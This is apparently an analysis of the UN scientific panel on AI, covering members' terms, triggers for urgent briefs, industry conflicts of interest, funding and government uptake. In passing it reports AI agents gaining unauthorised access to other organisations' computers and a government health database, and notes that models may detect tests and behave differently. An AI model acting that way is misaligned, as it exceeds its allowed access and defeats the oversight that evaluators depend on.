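Applications for the present Panel closed on 31 October 2025. Someone who became a leading expert on AI agents in November 2025 cannot get a seat until February 2029 unless the General Assembly finds a way to fill a vacancy. Members do keep learning, and most are active researchers. But hands-on knowledge of the newest systems goes out of date fastest, and only a few members had it to begin with.

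The 2029 handover could also leave a gap. If the next selection takes 170 days, it must begin by 26 August 2028 for new members to start when the old ones leave. The UN would need to set that start date well in advance, but the resolution does not specify one.

Staggered terms would deal with both problems. The UN could replace 13 or 14 members every year, so new specialists would wait at most about a year for an opening and roughly two-thirds of the Panel would always have experience. To start the rotation, the General Assembly could extend the terms of some present members by one or two years, perhaps choosing them by lot. But officials would then have to run a selection every year, and at 170 days each, selections would take up nearly half their time. It would also be harder to balance region, gender and discipline among 13 people than among 40. And governments would vote on members every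 year, so a state that disliked a recent report could soon use its vote to object. Replacing half the Panel every 18 months or two years might be a better compromise. The General Assembly would have to approve any of these changes, and could do so when it reviews the Panel's terms of reference.

A reserve list, like the one the European Commission keeps for the EU panel, is a smaller step. The UN must have turned down many applicants who were good enough. If the General Assembly approved 20 of them in advance as substitutes, filling a vacancy could take only days. Reserve candidates may join an AI company or lose interest, so officials would need to renew their disclosures every year. The list would be most useful if it included each candidate's specialism, so that a departing economist's seat did not go to another machine learning expert.

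Outside specialists can join fastest, since the resolution already lets the Panel consult them informally. After the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further with the Panel, dpa-AFX reported. Someone from a testing institute could help a working group for three months. People from the labs know the most about the newest systems but also have the clearest conflicts of interest, so the Panel would be wise to have them check facts but not help draw conclusions.

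### Triggers for emergency briefs

The Panel has not said publicly what would make it write an urgent brief. Without a rule, members may lose days deciding whether an event is serious enough, and outsiders may suspect politics whenever the Panel stays silent. It could adopt a short list of triggers, for example:

- an AI system gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers
- a developer announces that a model has crossed its own highest risk threshold
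- new evidence contradicts a main finding in the latest annual report

In a rough test using the summer of 2026, the triggers would have applied at least three times in seven weeks. The first would have applied to the Hugging Face disclosure on 16 July and to Anthropic's on 30 July. The second would have applied on 1 September, when OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, September 2026, *Path to Astra*). A Panel that wrote a full brief each time would do little else, so it would have to treat similar incidents together, as it could have done with the first two.

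A panel could also respond in two stages. Within two weeks of a trigger, a small group would publish a one- or two-page note on what is known, who says so, and what remains unclear. The full brief would follow within about three months. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the first note would have been due on 30 July, nearly four weeks before METR's investigation. It would have relied almost entirely on what the two companies had said, and might well have got things wrong. But governments were reading the companies' accounts in the press anyway, and a note marking the unchecked claims would have helped them.

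The editorial group that the members set up in Madrid could write these notes, since it already makes urgent decisions between full meetings. Each note should name the members who wrote it and state clearly that the whole Panel has not yet reviewed it. Members who disagree could then object publicly within days, instead of waiting for the next annual report.

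## Can developers capture the panel?

No study appears to have shown a company or a government capturing an AI advisory panel. Tucker and colleagues, who have made the most detailed criticism of the UN Panel's independence, stress that the gaps they found are "not evidence of capture". The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the Panel is new and outsiders would struggle to detect capture. But they can check how well the Panel's rules protect its membership, money, evidence and choice of questions.

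### Members who work for companies

Eight of the 40 members hold a current company post, according to the biographies published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Tuka Alhanai | Ghamut, an AI services firm | Founding partner |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
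| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist |

Oweke counts four members with primary positions at large American technology companies, presumably Tadesse, Barral, Nickel and Savarese. He adds that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. A researcher whose employer can block a paper may also hesitate to include unfavourable findings in a UN report.

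The biographies are short, so the count probably misses some ties. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud, and Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski each co-founded an AI company. Marivate's university chair is named after Absa, a South African bank. The biographies do not show whether Wang still owns Alibaba shares, or which of the Panel's professors consult for developers.

None of these posts breaks the rules. Oweke recalls wide agreement during the negotiations that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies, but the UN General Assembly barred the employees of only one organization, the UN itself. The limit of two members per affiliation has not mattered so far because each of the eight companies has only one. It would stop Google from taking five seats, but it would allow 20 developers with two seats each to fill the whole Panel. The resolution also doesn't define "affiliation",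 so it is unclear whether employees of Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake, would count toward the same limit.

The main safeguard is disclosure. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests at nomination, and members must keep their declarations current. Seven civil-society organisations had asked for ongoing disclosure in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), which called for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance".

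When the negotiators made disclosure compulsory again, they also narrowed the wording of the requirement. The voluntary version in the second revision (United Nations, 2025) covered "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest", while the final text refers to "all conflicts of interest". Under the final wording, a candidate might leave out shares in a chip company on the grounds that they are only a potential conflict.

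A bigger problem is that the resolution does not say who reads the declarations, whether the public may see them, or which ties disqualify someone. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report, and the UN does not appear to have published any elsewhere. The UN presents disclosure as the way to safeguard members' impartiality. Disclosure to UN officials lets them act on a conflict, but it does not help readers decide how far to trust a passage in the panel's report.

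According to the preliminary report for the United Nations, each member also formally declared, on becoming a UN "expert on mission", that they would not seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". For a member who is a research director at Meta, this can only describe how he is supposed to behave. The declaration forbids members from taking a manager's instructions on what to write, but people can favour their employer without being told to.

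The resolution has no rule on when members must step aside from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. The preliminary report's references include Google DeepMind's safety framework, a paper on Meta's Llama models and a post from Sberbank about its GigaChat models. Barral, Nickel and Neznamov may well have left the passages citing these sources to others, but no published rule required them to.

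### What financial ties do to experts' votes

The best evidence on members' conflicts of interest comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines, because their members vote on named products and declare their financial ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members stepped aside. Some kinds of conflict were weakly related to voting. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

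*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in the company's favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on that company's advisory board and on no competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

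Suppose a member without ties is equally likely to vote for or against a drug. An odds ratio of 1.49 would then mean that a member with ties has about a 60% chance of voting in favour, and a ratio of 4.97 would mean about 83%. Neither study proves that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire scientists who already like their products.

Suppose the UN Panel's 40 members voted on whether to soften a sentence. If the 32 without company posts split evenly and the other eight leaned as strongly as those advisory-board members, the softer version would get about 23 votes, three more than in an even split. Those three votes could decide only a close question. The Panel looks for a "sufficient majority" but doesn't state its size, so nobody outside can say how often three votes would matter.

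The finding about exclusive ties probably applies to AI too, and suggests that a full-time job at one developer is more worrying than small grants from several. But the finding about mixed ties may be falsely reassuring. In an FDA vote, one company's gain is often a competitor's loss, so ties to both can cancel out. AI developers also share some interests, such as avoiding compulsory outside testing, and a member with ties to five developers might well favor those shared interests. The FDA studies covered votes on particular companies' products and were not designed to detect bias toward interests that companies share.

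### Professors who depend on industry

Reserving every seat for academics would not remove developers' influence. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. It also reports that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

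Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied the funding of AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The rest may differ, and four rich universities do not represent the field. Professors in Recife or Kampala may receive less company money, or may depend more on free access to a company's models.

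*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the European Commission cannot hope to "actively manage" conflicts of interest on the EU panel, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and capturing academia. This seems too pessimistic about individuals but about right on the incentives. Neither of the two studies tested whether company-funded academics judge AI's risks differently from other academics, and a professor with a Google grant can still write a harsh paper about Google. But a researcher who needs a company's computing power next year has a reason to study something else. Oweke points out that industry funding already tilts AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel that only synthesises existing research will inherit that tilt, even if all its members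 are scrupulous.

### Money for the Panel

The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. None of these is a frontier developer, although Tucker and colleagues describe the Omidyar money, which comes from the founder of eBay, as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". A frontier developer could contribute next year, because the General Assembly encouraged private-sector contributions as long as they "are made public in the interest of full transparency".

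So far the UN has published contributors' names but not the amounts they gave. It does not separate money from in-kind help or list any conditions. Readers cannot tell whether Omidyar paid for a few plane tickets or half of the staff. This disclosure may meet the literal requirements of the resolution, but it is hard to call it fully transparent.

Panel members are unpaid, so a donor cannot threaten their salaries. Money would more plausibly influence the Panel through the secretariat. The secretariat's published staff list assigns two people in the UN technology office to fundraising and logistics, and other staff there coordinate the secretariat's support. Someone worried about next year's budget might innocently suggest that a brief on a donor's favourite subject would be timely. The Panel could refuse, and there is no sign that anyone has made such a suggestion.

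Few funders support this kind of work, so the same ones often fund groups on several sides. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, has also received grants from the Omidyar Network, as it discloses in an editor's note under the article. Readers can take that tie into account, but they cannot easily do the same for a UN Panel member's ties.

### Dependence on developers' data

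The Panel says in its preliminary report that companies largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of then relying on the same evidence without saying how it corrects for the weakness. This criticism is largely fair, since the report's account of Anthropic's Mythos Preview draws on Anthropic's own publications, and its scores for one difficult exam come from Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. Their example of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete is weaker, because that estimate comes from METR, which does not develop models but does need developers' cooperation to test unreleased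 ones.

Selective publication can mislead a panel even if every published result is accurate:

*worrying share of published results = f·p / (f·p + (1 − f)·q)*

Here *f* is the share of a company's tests with worrying results, *p* is the share of those results that it publishes, and *q* is the share of reassuring results that it publishes. Suppose 40% of tests raise concerns, and the company publishes a quarter of those results and all of the reassuring ones. Only 14% of the published results will look worrying. Forty honest experts could read every published result and still badly underestimate the problem, and replacing them would not help.

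The bias can also go the other way. A developer may publicise an alarming result because it wants to look responsible, or because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. The Panel cannot tell which way a company's published results are biased unless it knows what the company left out.

Some evidence does not depend on what developers choose to share. The Panel mentions databases of AI incidents kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, users' own reports, and the serious-incident reports that providers of high-risk systems will have to file in the EU. None of these replaces access to models. Incident databases mostly contain harms that someone noticed, and developers cannot monitor how people use open models after downloading them. Outside tests can also mislead, because models may detect a test and behave differently during it. One promising countermeasure is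 to train a classifier on a model's internal activity to detect dishonesty, but for closed models this requires deeper access than developers usually give.

### Who frames the questions

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel's report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems produce. They say this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They object that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

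The Panel could easily publish such an explanation, and it should. But the emphasis doesn't clearly help developers. Some critics believe that talk of catastrophe makes companies' products sound more powerful and leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Others think it leads to the licensing and testing that companies want to avoid. Both effects are plausible, so the choice of topic is poor evidence of capture.

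Little in the text looks like a favour to industry. Developers would probably like the Panel's complaint that countries have introduced AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules and compliance costs". They would be less happy to read that they set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, or that market concentration lets companies charge excessive prices. The Panel also lists regulatory capture among the possible consequences of concentrated AI capacity.

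The tobacco industry's campaign against the WHO is the best-documented attempt to influence an international scientific body. An expert committee appointed by the WHO reconstructed the campaign from internal documents that companies had released because of US lawsuits. Its report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities at the World Health Organization* (2000), shows that companies worked through seemingly independent organisations, secretly paid scientists, and tried to turn other UN agencies against the WHO's tobacco work.

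Ong and Glantz (2000) examined one part of the campaign in *Tobacco Industry Efforts Subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's Second-Hand Smoke Study*. The agency, part of the WHO, spent about $2 million over ten years on a study of lung cancer in non-smokers. Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in one year on its response, and up to $4 million on research to counter the expected findings. The companies also planned to shape press coverage and lobby governments. The study estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16%, but the margin of error included no increase in risk, which allowed the industry to claim that there was none.

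Some of this could happen with AI. A company that dislikes a finding can pay for competing studies, or tell journalists that an uncertain result shows nothing, without having anyone on the Panel. Declarations by the 40 members would not reveal this. The documents became public years after the events, so the lack of evidence that AI companies are doing the same is only weak evidence that they are not.

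But AI differs from tobacco in important ways. The WHO could study smoking by comparing patients, without cigarette companies' help, whereas an AI panel needs developers' cooperation for some of its most important evidence. Tobacco companies were also united against a finding that threatened their whole business, while AI developers disagree publicly about regulation. And AI has large benefits that a panel must also assess, so a favourable finding about AI is less suspicious than one about cigarettes would be.

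### Ties to states

Ukraine objected to Neznamov's ties with the Russian state on the basis of "available information", according to UNRIC, presumably because its delegation had not been shown his declaration. His biography supports the claim that he has such ties. He is a managing director at Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Sberbank also develops large language models, so his job there ties him to a developer as well as a government.

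Ukraine is at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object. But a rule strict enough to exclude Neznamov would probably exclude others too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the Panel's donors. Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency, and Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, which a Chinese provincial government helped to found. These cases differ mostly in what would happen to each person if they contradicted their government, and UN officials would find that very awkward to judge in public.

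Publishing declarations would avoid some of the awkwardness, because each government could draw its own conclusions. The UN could also say which members a government had nominated, as IPBES does for its candidates. Outsiders know that Russia nominated Neznamov only because Ukraine said so.

A single member has little power over the Panel's text, and governments have better ways to influence it than through one member. A member who wants the Panel to survive the General Assembly's 2027 review might prefer not to offend a large bloc of states in that year's report, and a declaration of interests would not reveal that motive.

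### Why include people from industry at all?

Members with company posts are also some of the Panel's most relevant experts. Four members have biographies that clearly connect them to work on frontier systems. Three of them, Barral, Nickel and Savarese, work for companies, so a ban on company staff would have left only Bengio. Morse and colleagues write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector insight while avoiding conflicts of interest, but this is hard to do.

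Company researchers know things that are hard to learn from papers. They may recognise that a benchmark score came from unusually favourable settings, or that a safeguard in a published framework rarely works in practice. An academic who has never trained a large model could easily miss both.

The argument is weaker for unreleased systems, which are where governments most need help. Employees usually have to keep such systems confidential, so they are least free to share their most valuable knowledge. They may also lack access to these systems themselves. Barral, for example, specialises in imaging and robotics, and may know little about Google's next language model. Appointing a company employee therefore brings the full conflict of interest to the Panel but only part of the company's knowledge. A formal request to the company might produce more information.

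### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would reduce | Main drawback | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar current company staff | Loyalty to an employer | Fewer frontier specialists | General Assembly |
| Recusal | Influence over passages about a member's employer | Little use on industry-wide questions | The Panel |
| Limit per working group | Control of a single subject | Some conflicts remain | The Panel |
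| Separate industry council | Developers' need for seats | Gives lobbyists regular access | The Panel, through informal consultation |
| Pooled or public funding | Donors' influence | More dependence on states | Governments and the UN Secretariat |
| Guaranteed access to data | Selective disclosure | Needs national or regional laws | Governments |

Morse and colleagues combine several of these. Their central expert committee would exclude anyone who currently works in industry or government, and consultants who receive significant payments from either, but would allow former employees. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties, or 15% to 20% of the group. The UN Panel's eight company members make up 20% of the panel, which roughly fits the limit for working groups, but none of them could join the central committee.

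The limit per group seems a good idea for the UN Panel even if nobody loses a seat. The Panel does not appear to have published the membership of its seven groups. If four of the eight members from companies joined a science group of ten, they would make up 40% of the group that writes about frontier models. The Panel could prevent this by asking some of them to join other groups.

In the Oxford proposal, developers would also have an industry council that meets the experts at least three times a year and comments on the working draft. It would include large and small developers, as well as companies that build applications or use AI. A parallel council would represent civil society. The industry council could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed. Competitors will seldom agree, but when they do, the footnote will show readers where the industry as a whole disagrees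 with the scientists. The danger is that companies will see the findings early and start lobbying against them. Publishing their comments next to the experts' replies would make such lobbying more visible.

A ban on current company staff, like the one for the EU panel, is the clearest rule and the easiest to enforce. Applying it halfway through the present terms would be a mistake, because the UN Panel would lose a fifth of its members and has no quick way to replace them. For the 2029 selection, the UN could bar current employees of frontier developers and look for former employees and people who test models at public institutes. A waiting period of a year or two for former employees would help, because someone who left a developer last month may still own its shares or hope to return.

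Until then, recusal is the natural remedy, and the Panel could adopt it at its next meeting. It works best for passages that name a company. Barral could answer factual questions about Google's safety framework, then leave while others decide what to say about it. But if she had to leave whenever a finding affected Google, she would miss most of the discussion of frontier AI, and the Panel would lose the knowledge it presumably wanted from her.

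Tucker and colleagues propose a standing conflict-of-interest committee to decide when a tie is serious enough to act on, and describe how other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They favour the European approach, which seems right for the UN Panel. A confidential review could work if readers trusted the reviewers, but the UN has not named them. Publication might deter a few candidates who value their privacy, but that is acceptable for a body whose authority rests on independence.

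Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common pool, so that no donor's money supports a particular product. They also want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and the UN technology office, which has its own policy agenda. Paying for everything from the UN's regular budget would remove private donors altogether. However, the United States owes the largest share of that budget and voted against the Panel's members, so the Panel would depend on the United States instead of private donors. A pool with many contributors and a cap on each share looks safer. The amounts already received could also be published at no cost.

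None of these measures gives the Panel better data. Better data would require governments to make developers report their test results, or to let public institutes share what they find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, argues that progress in measuring AI's risks depends on independent evaluation and "transparent and tiered disclosure". In a tiered system, the public might see a summary of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, while a few vetted experts read the details.

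Without waiting for new laws, the Panel could send every frontier developer the same questions each year, including how many safety tests the company ran and how many it published, and then print the answers and the names of companies that did not reply. It could also label each important figure in its report as coming from a developer, a group that a developer funds, or an independent tester. A minister who sees that most of the reassuring figures come from developers will know to ask for another source.

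## Do governments use the advice?

Morse and colleagues expect governments to heed a scientific body more readily if they helped form it. The UN Panel is too new for a proper test of this, but older bodies provide some evidence.

### Research on influential assessments

*Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, 2006) is a good place to start. Its cases include groundwater on the US Great Plains, seasonal climate forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe, persistent chemical pollutants, and planning for sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii. All four editors also co-wrote *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, the best-known study of credibility, salience and legitimacy.

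The study traced how each assessment came about and what its intended users did with it, then compared cases and audiences to explain why some assessments mattered more than others. An assessment counted as influential if it led to new laws, but also if it changed who took part in a debate, how participants described the problem, or what they thought their own interests were.

Many assessments had little effect on policy, and the rest often influenced it slowly and indirectly. The influential ones tended to involve a long exchange between experts and users, with the users helping to decide which questions to ask. Frank Biermann, whose chapter bears most directly on who sits on a panel, found that people in India were wary of global assessments in which few experts from developing countries had taken part.

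These findings support recruiting a panel's members widely and giving governments a say in its questions, but they give less support to letting governments edit its answers. The findings are limited because the researchers chose cases they expected to be instructive, and nobody can observe what governments would have done without the assessment.

### How the ozone panels influenced a treaty

The strongest case of influence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty ties expert assessments to a regular decision:

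1. Governments ask for an assessment at least every four years, and can put extra questions to the experts in between.
2. Three panels report, one on the science of the ozone layer, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. Governments do not approve the reports line by line.
3. The treaty's members meet every year and can "adjust" it on the basis of the assessments, for example by bringing forward the date for ending use of a chemical it already covers.
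4. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries.
5. An adjustment normally binds every member six months after formal notice, without going back to national parliaments. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries must ratify.

The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. The first assessments appeared in 1989. Governments agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

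Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technology assessments. Many of the experts came from companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals, so they knew where the chemicals could be replaced and how soon. Negotiators could then set a deadline that industry could not easily call impossible.

However, the panels had favourable conditions. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes were becoming available, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public. Governments would probably have tightened the treaty somewhat anyway, but the assessments gave them a deadline for considering changes and evidence on how much tightening was feasible.

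### Good science that changed little

The US Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980 to study acid rain for ten years. Federal agencies ran it and spent more than $500 million. Critics said a 1987 interim summary played down the damage, but the research itself was widely respected. Congress passed its main law on acid rain in November 1990, before the programme published its final integrated assessment in 1991.

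The government created, funded and staffed this programme, then legislated largely without its conclusions. Before the vote, legislators needed to know what different cuts in pollution would cost and achieve.

The IPCC's influence is harder to judge. Governments elect its leaders and approve its summaries line by line, but they can agree to a statement about warming and still approve a coal plant. By the IPCC's own figures, global greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990. Still, its first report helped prepare the way for the 1992 climate convention, and emissions might have risen further without the IPCC. Cutting emissions also costs far more than replacing the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans.

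In this small set of cases, state control over a panel's membership and text poorly predicts whether governments act on its advice. Governments acted most on the advice of the ozone panels. They did not have to approve those panels' text, but the findings fed into a regular decision. The UN Panel's reports feed into no such decision. They go to the Global Dialogue, which is "not a negotiating forum", according to the UN's page on the Dialogue.

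### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, and reported attendance varies. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100. Some sources may have counted registrations and others people in the room.

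The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gave the Panel's report one hour on the first morning, followed by two hours of speeches by governments. Guterres had already told delegates what he took from it. In the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he draws three warnings from the report:

- AI is spreading and acting on its own faster than institutions can adapt.
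- A handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent.
- Machine-made lies can persuade as well as the truth.

He then set out priorities, including common methods for testing frontier systems, a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, and disclosure of data centres' environmental impacts. He was using the report to argue for policies that he already favoured, though his speech made them sound like a response to the science. He had launched the environmental initiative two weeks earlier, before the Panel published, and more than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a capacity-building network that he also promoted.

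The next day, the Costa Rican co-chair of the session on safety made one of the clearest uses of the report by a government's representative. In opening the session, she cited the Panel's figures on how many notable models come from the United States and China. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she also cited the Panel's finding that 118 countries are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. She used these figures to argue that countries should agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue.

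The Panel's supporters had hoped that countries without a frontier developer would use shared evidence to make specific proposals, as Costa Rica did here. But Costa Rica had also co-facilitated the resolution that created the Panel, so it was already inclined to use the Panel's work. The figure of 118 had already appeared in the High-Level Advisory Body's 2024 report, which counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

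Other speakers treated the Panel as useful without saying what they would do differently because of it. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, wanted governments to invest in the Panel's work and connect it with other safety assessments. Amandeep Gill cited the Panel's point that officials have to oversee systems that keep changing, as well as fixed models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes him as having earlier called the realities in the report "impossible to set aside". His office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so his praise is weak evidence of demand from governments.

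Governments disagreed about principles that no scientific report can settle. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compares their written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements from the Group of 77 and China, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The article identifies one recurring theme on which governments might make commitments: access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it.

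### What the co-chairs took from it

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions require sustained investment and cooperation.
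- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

None of the four mentions the Panel or depends on a finding that only the Panel could have supplied. The second resembles the preliminary report's point about unequal access, but governments held that view before they read the report. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Submissions closed on 30 April, two months before the report came out.

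The co-chairs were also summarising for 193 countries without a negotiation, so they had good reason to choose points that nobody would dispute. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the basic difficulty of a universal forum is that including everyone makes it legitimate but makes substantive agreement harder. The omission of the Panel's more specific findings on AI agents or developers' safety tests is therefore weak evidence that governments rejected them.

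### Citation and influence

Citation counts are an unreliable measure of a report's influence, because a government may cite a report only because it likes the findings, or act on one without citing it. Suppose 30 governments set up AI testing institutes in the year after a report recommends better testing, and all of them cite it. If 25 had already decided to set one up, the report influenced at most five of those decisions. If another ten ministries changed their plans after reading the report but didn't cite it, a citation count would miss them.

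No law or negotiated text appears to have cited the UN Panel's report since July, but few governments could draft and pass a law that quickly. The Safety Report has been out longer and is indirectly linked to a California law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened, cites the Safety Report and draws on its categories of risk. Newsom's office said the state's frontier AI law, which he signed in September 2025, built on the California report's recommendations.

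Even this evidence is hard to interpret, because Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, had also helped write the Safety Report. He might have made much the same recommendations if the Safety Report had never existed. But working on it may have shaped his views, and assessments may influence policy more through people who move between the two than through citations.

Attention to AI has grown at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. On 23 September, two days after the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

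France had presumably planned a ministerial meeting well before the Panel's brief appeared, so the timing is weak evidence that the brief prompted it. The incidents had also frightened governments. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Panel more likely helped by giving ministers from countries without their own experts a common account of what had gone wrong. That account did not produce agreement on the UN's role. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, still warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

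The United States and China chose a separate channel. After a summit between their presidents in September, Washington announced a line of communication for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Published accounts do not appear to describe any role for the UN Panel or the Safety Report. The two governments could still use either informally, for example to agree on what counts as a loss of control, but each would probably rely first on its own agencies, especially for evidence it wants to keep secret.

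So far, there is more evidence of influence for the EU panel than for the UN Panel. Outsiders can trace a modest effect of the EU panel's members on an official act, the AI Office's questions to developers. There is no comparable evidence for the UN Panel yet.

### The 2027 review

The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel, provides for a high-level review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The UN says the Panel's annual reports and thematic briefs will feed into the review, so governments will be using the Panel's work while they judge the Panel itself.

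The second Dialogue will take place before that, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel will present its next annual report there. The new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will go to the review. Governments still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, according to the summary that the co-chairs are starting from.

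The review may come too early to judge influence fairly. By September 2027, governments will have had the Panel's first full annual report for only about four months. The ozone panels' first assessments led to tighter limits within about a year, but those governments already had a treaty to adjust. Citations from 2027 will also be an especially poor measure of influence, because supporters who want to save the UN Panel have a reason to cite it more that year and opponents have a reason to avoid citing it.

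The common understandings are a better test because governments have to negotiate them. If the co-chairs publish a draft before the Panel's report and another after the May meeting, outsiders can check whether any commitment changed and whether the change matches a new finding. Delegates could also say which finding persuaded them. A new sentence welcoming the Panel's work would prove very little, because most governments would easily accept it. It would be much better evidence that the advice mattered if governments that had opposed a commitment to share reports of incidents involving AI agents backed one after reading the Panel's report.
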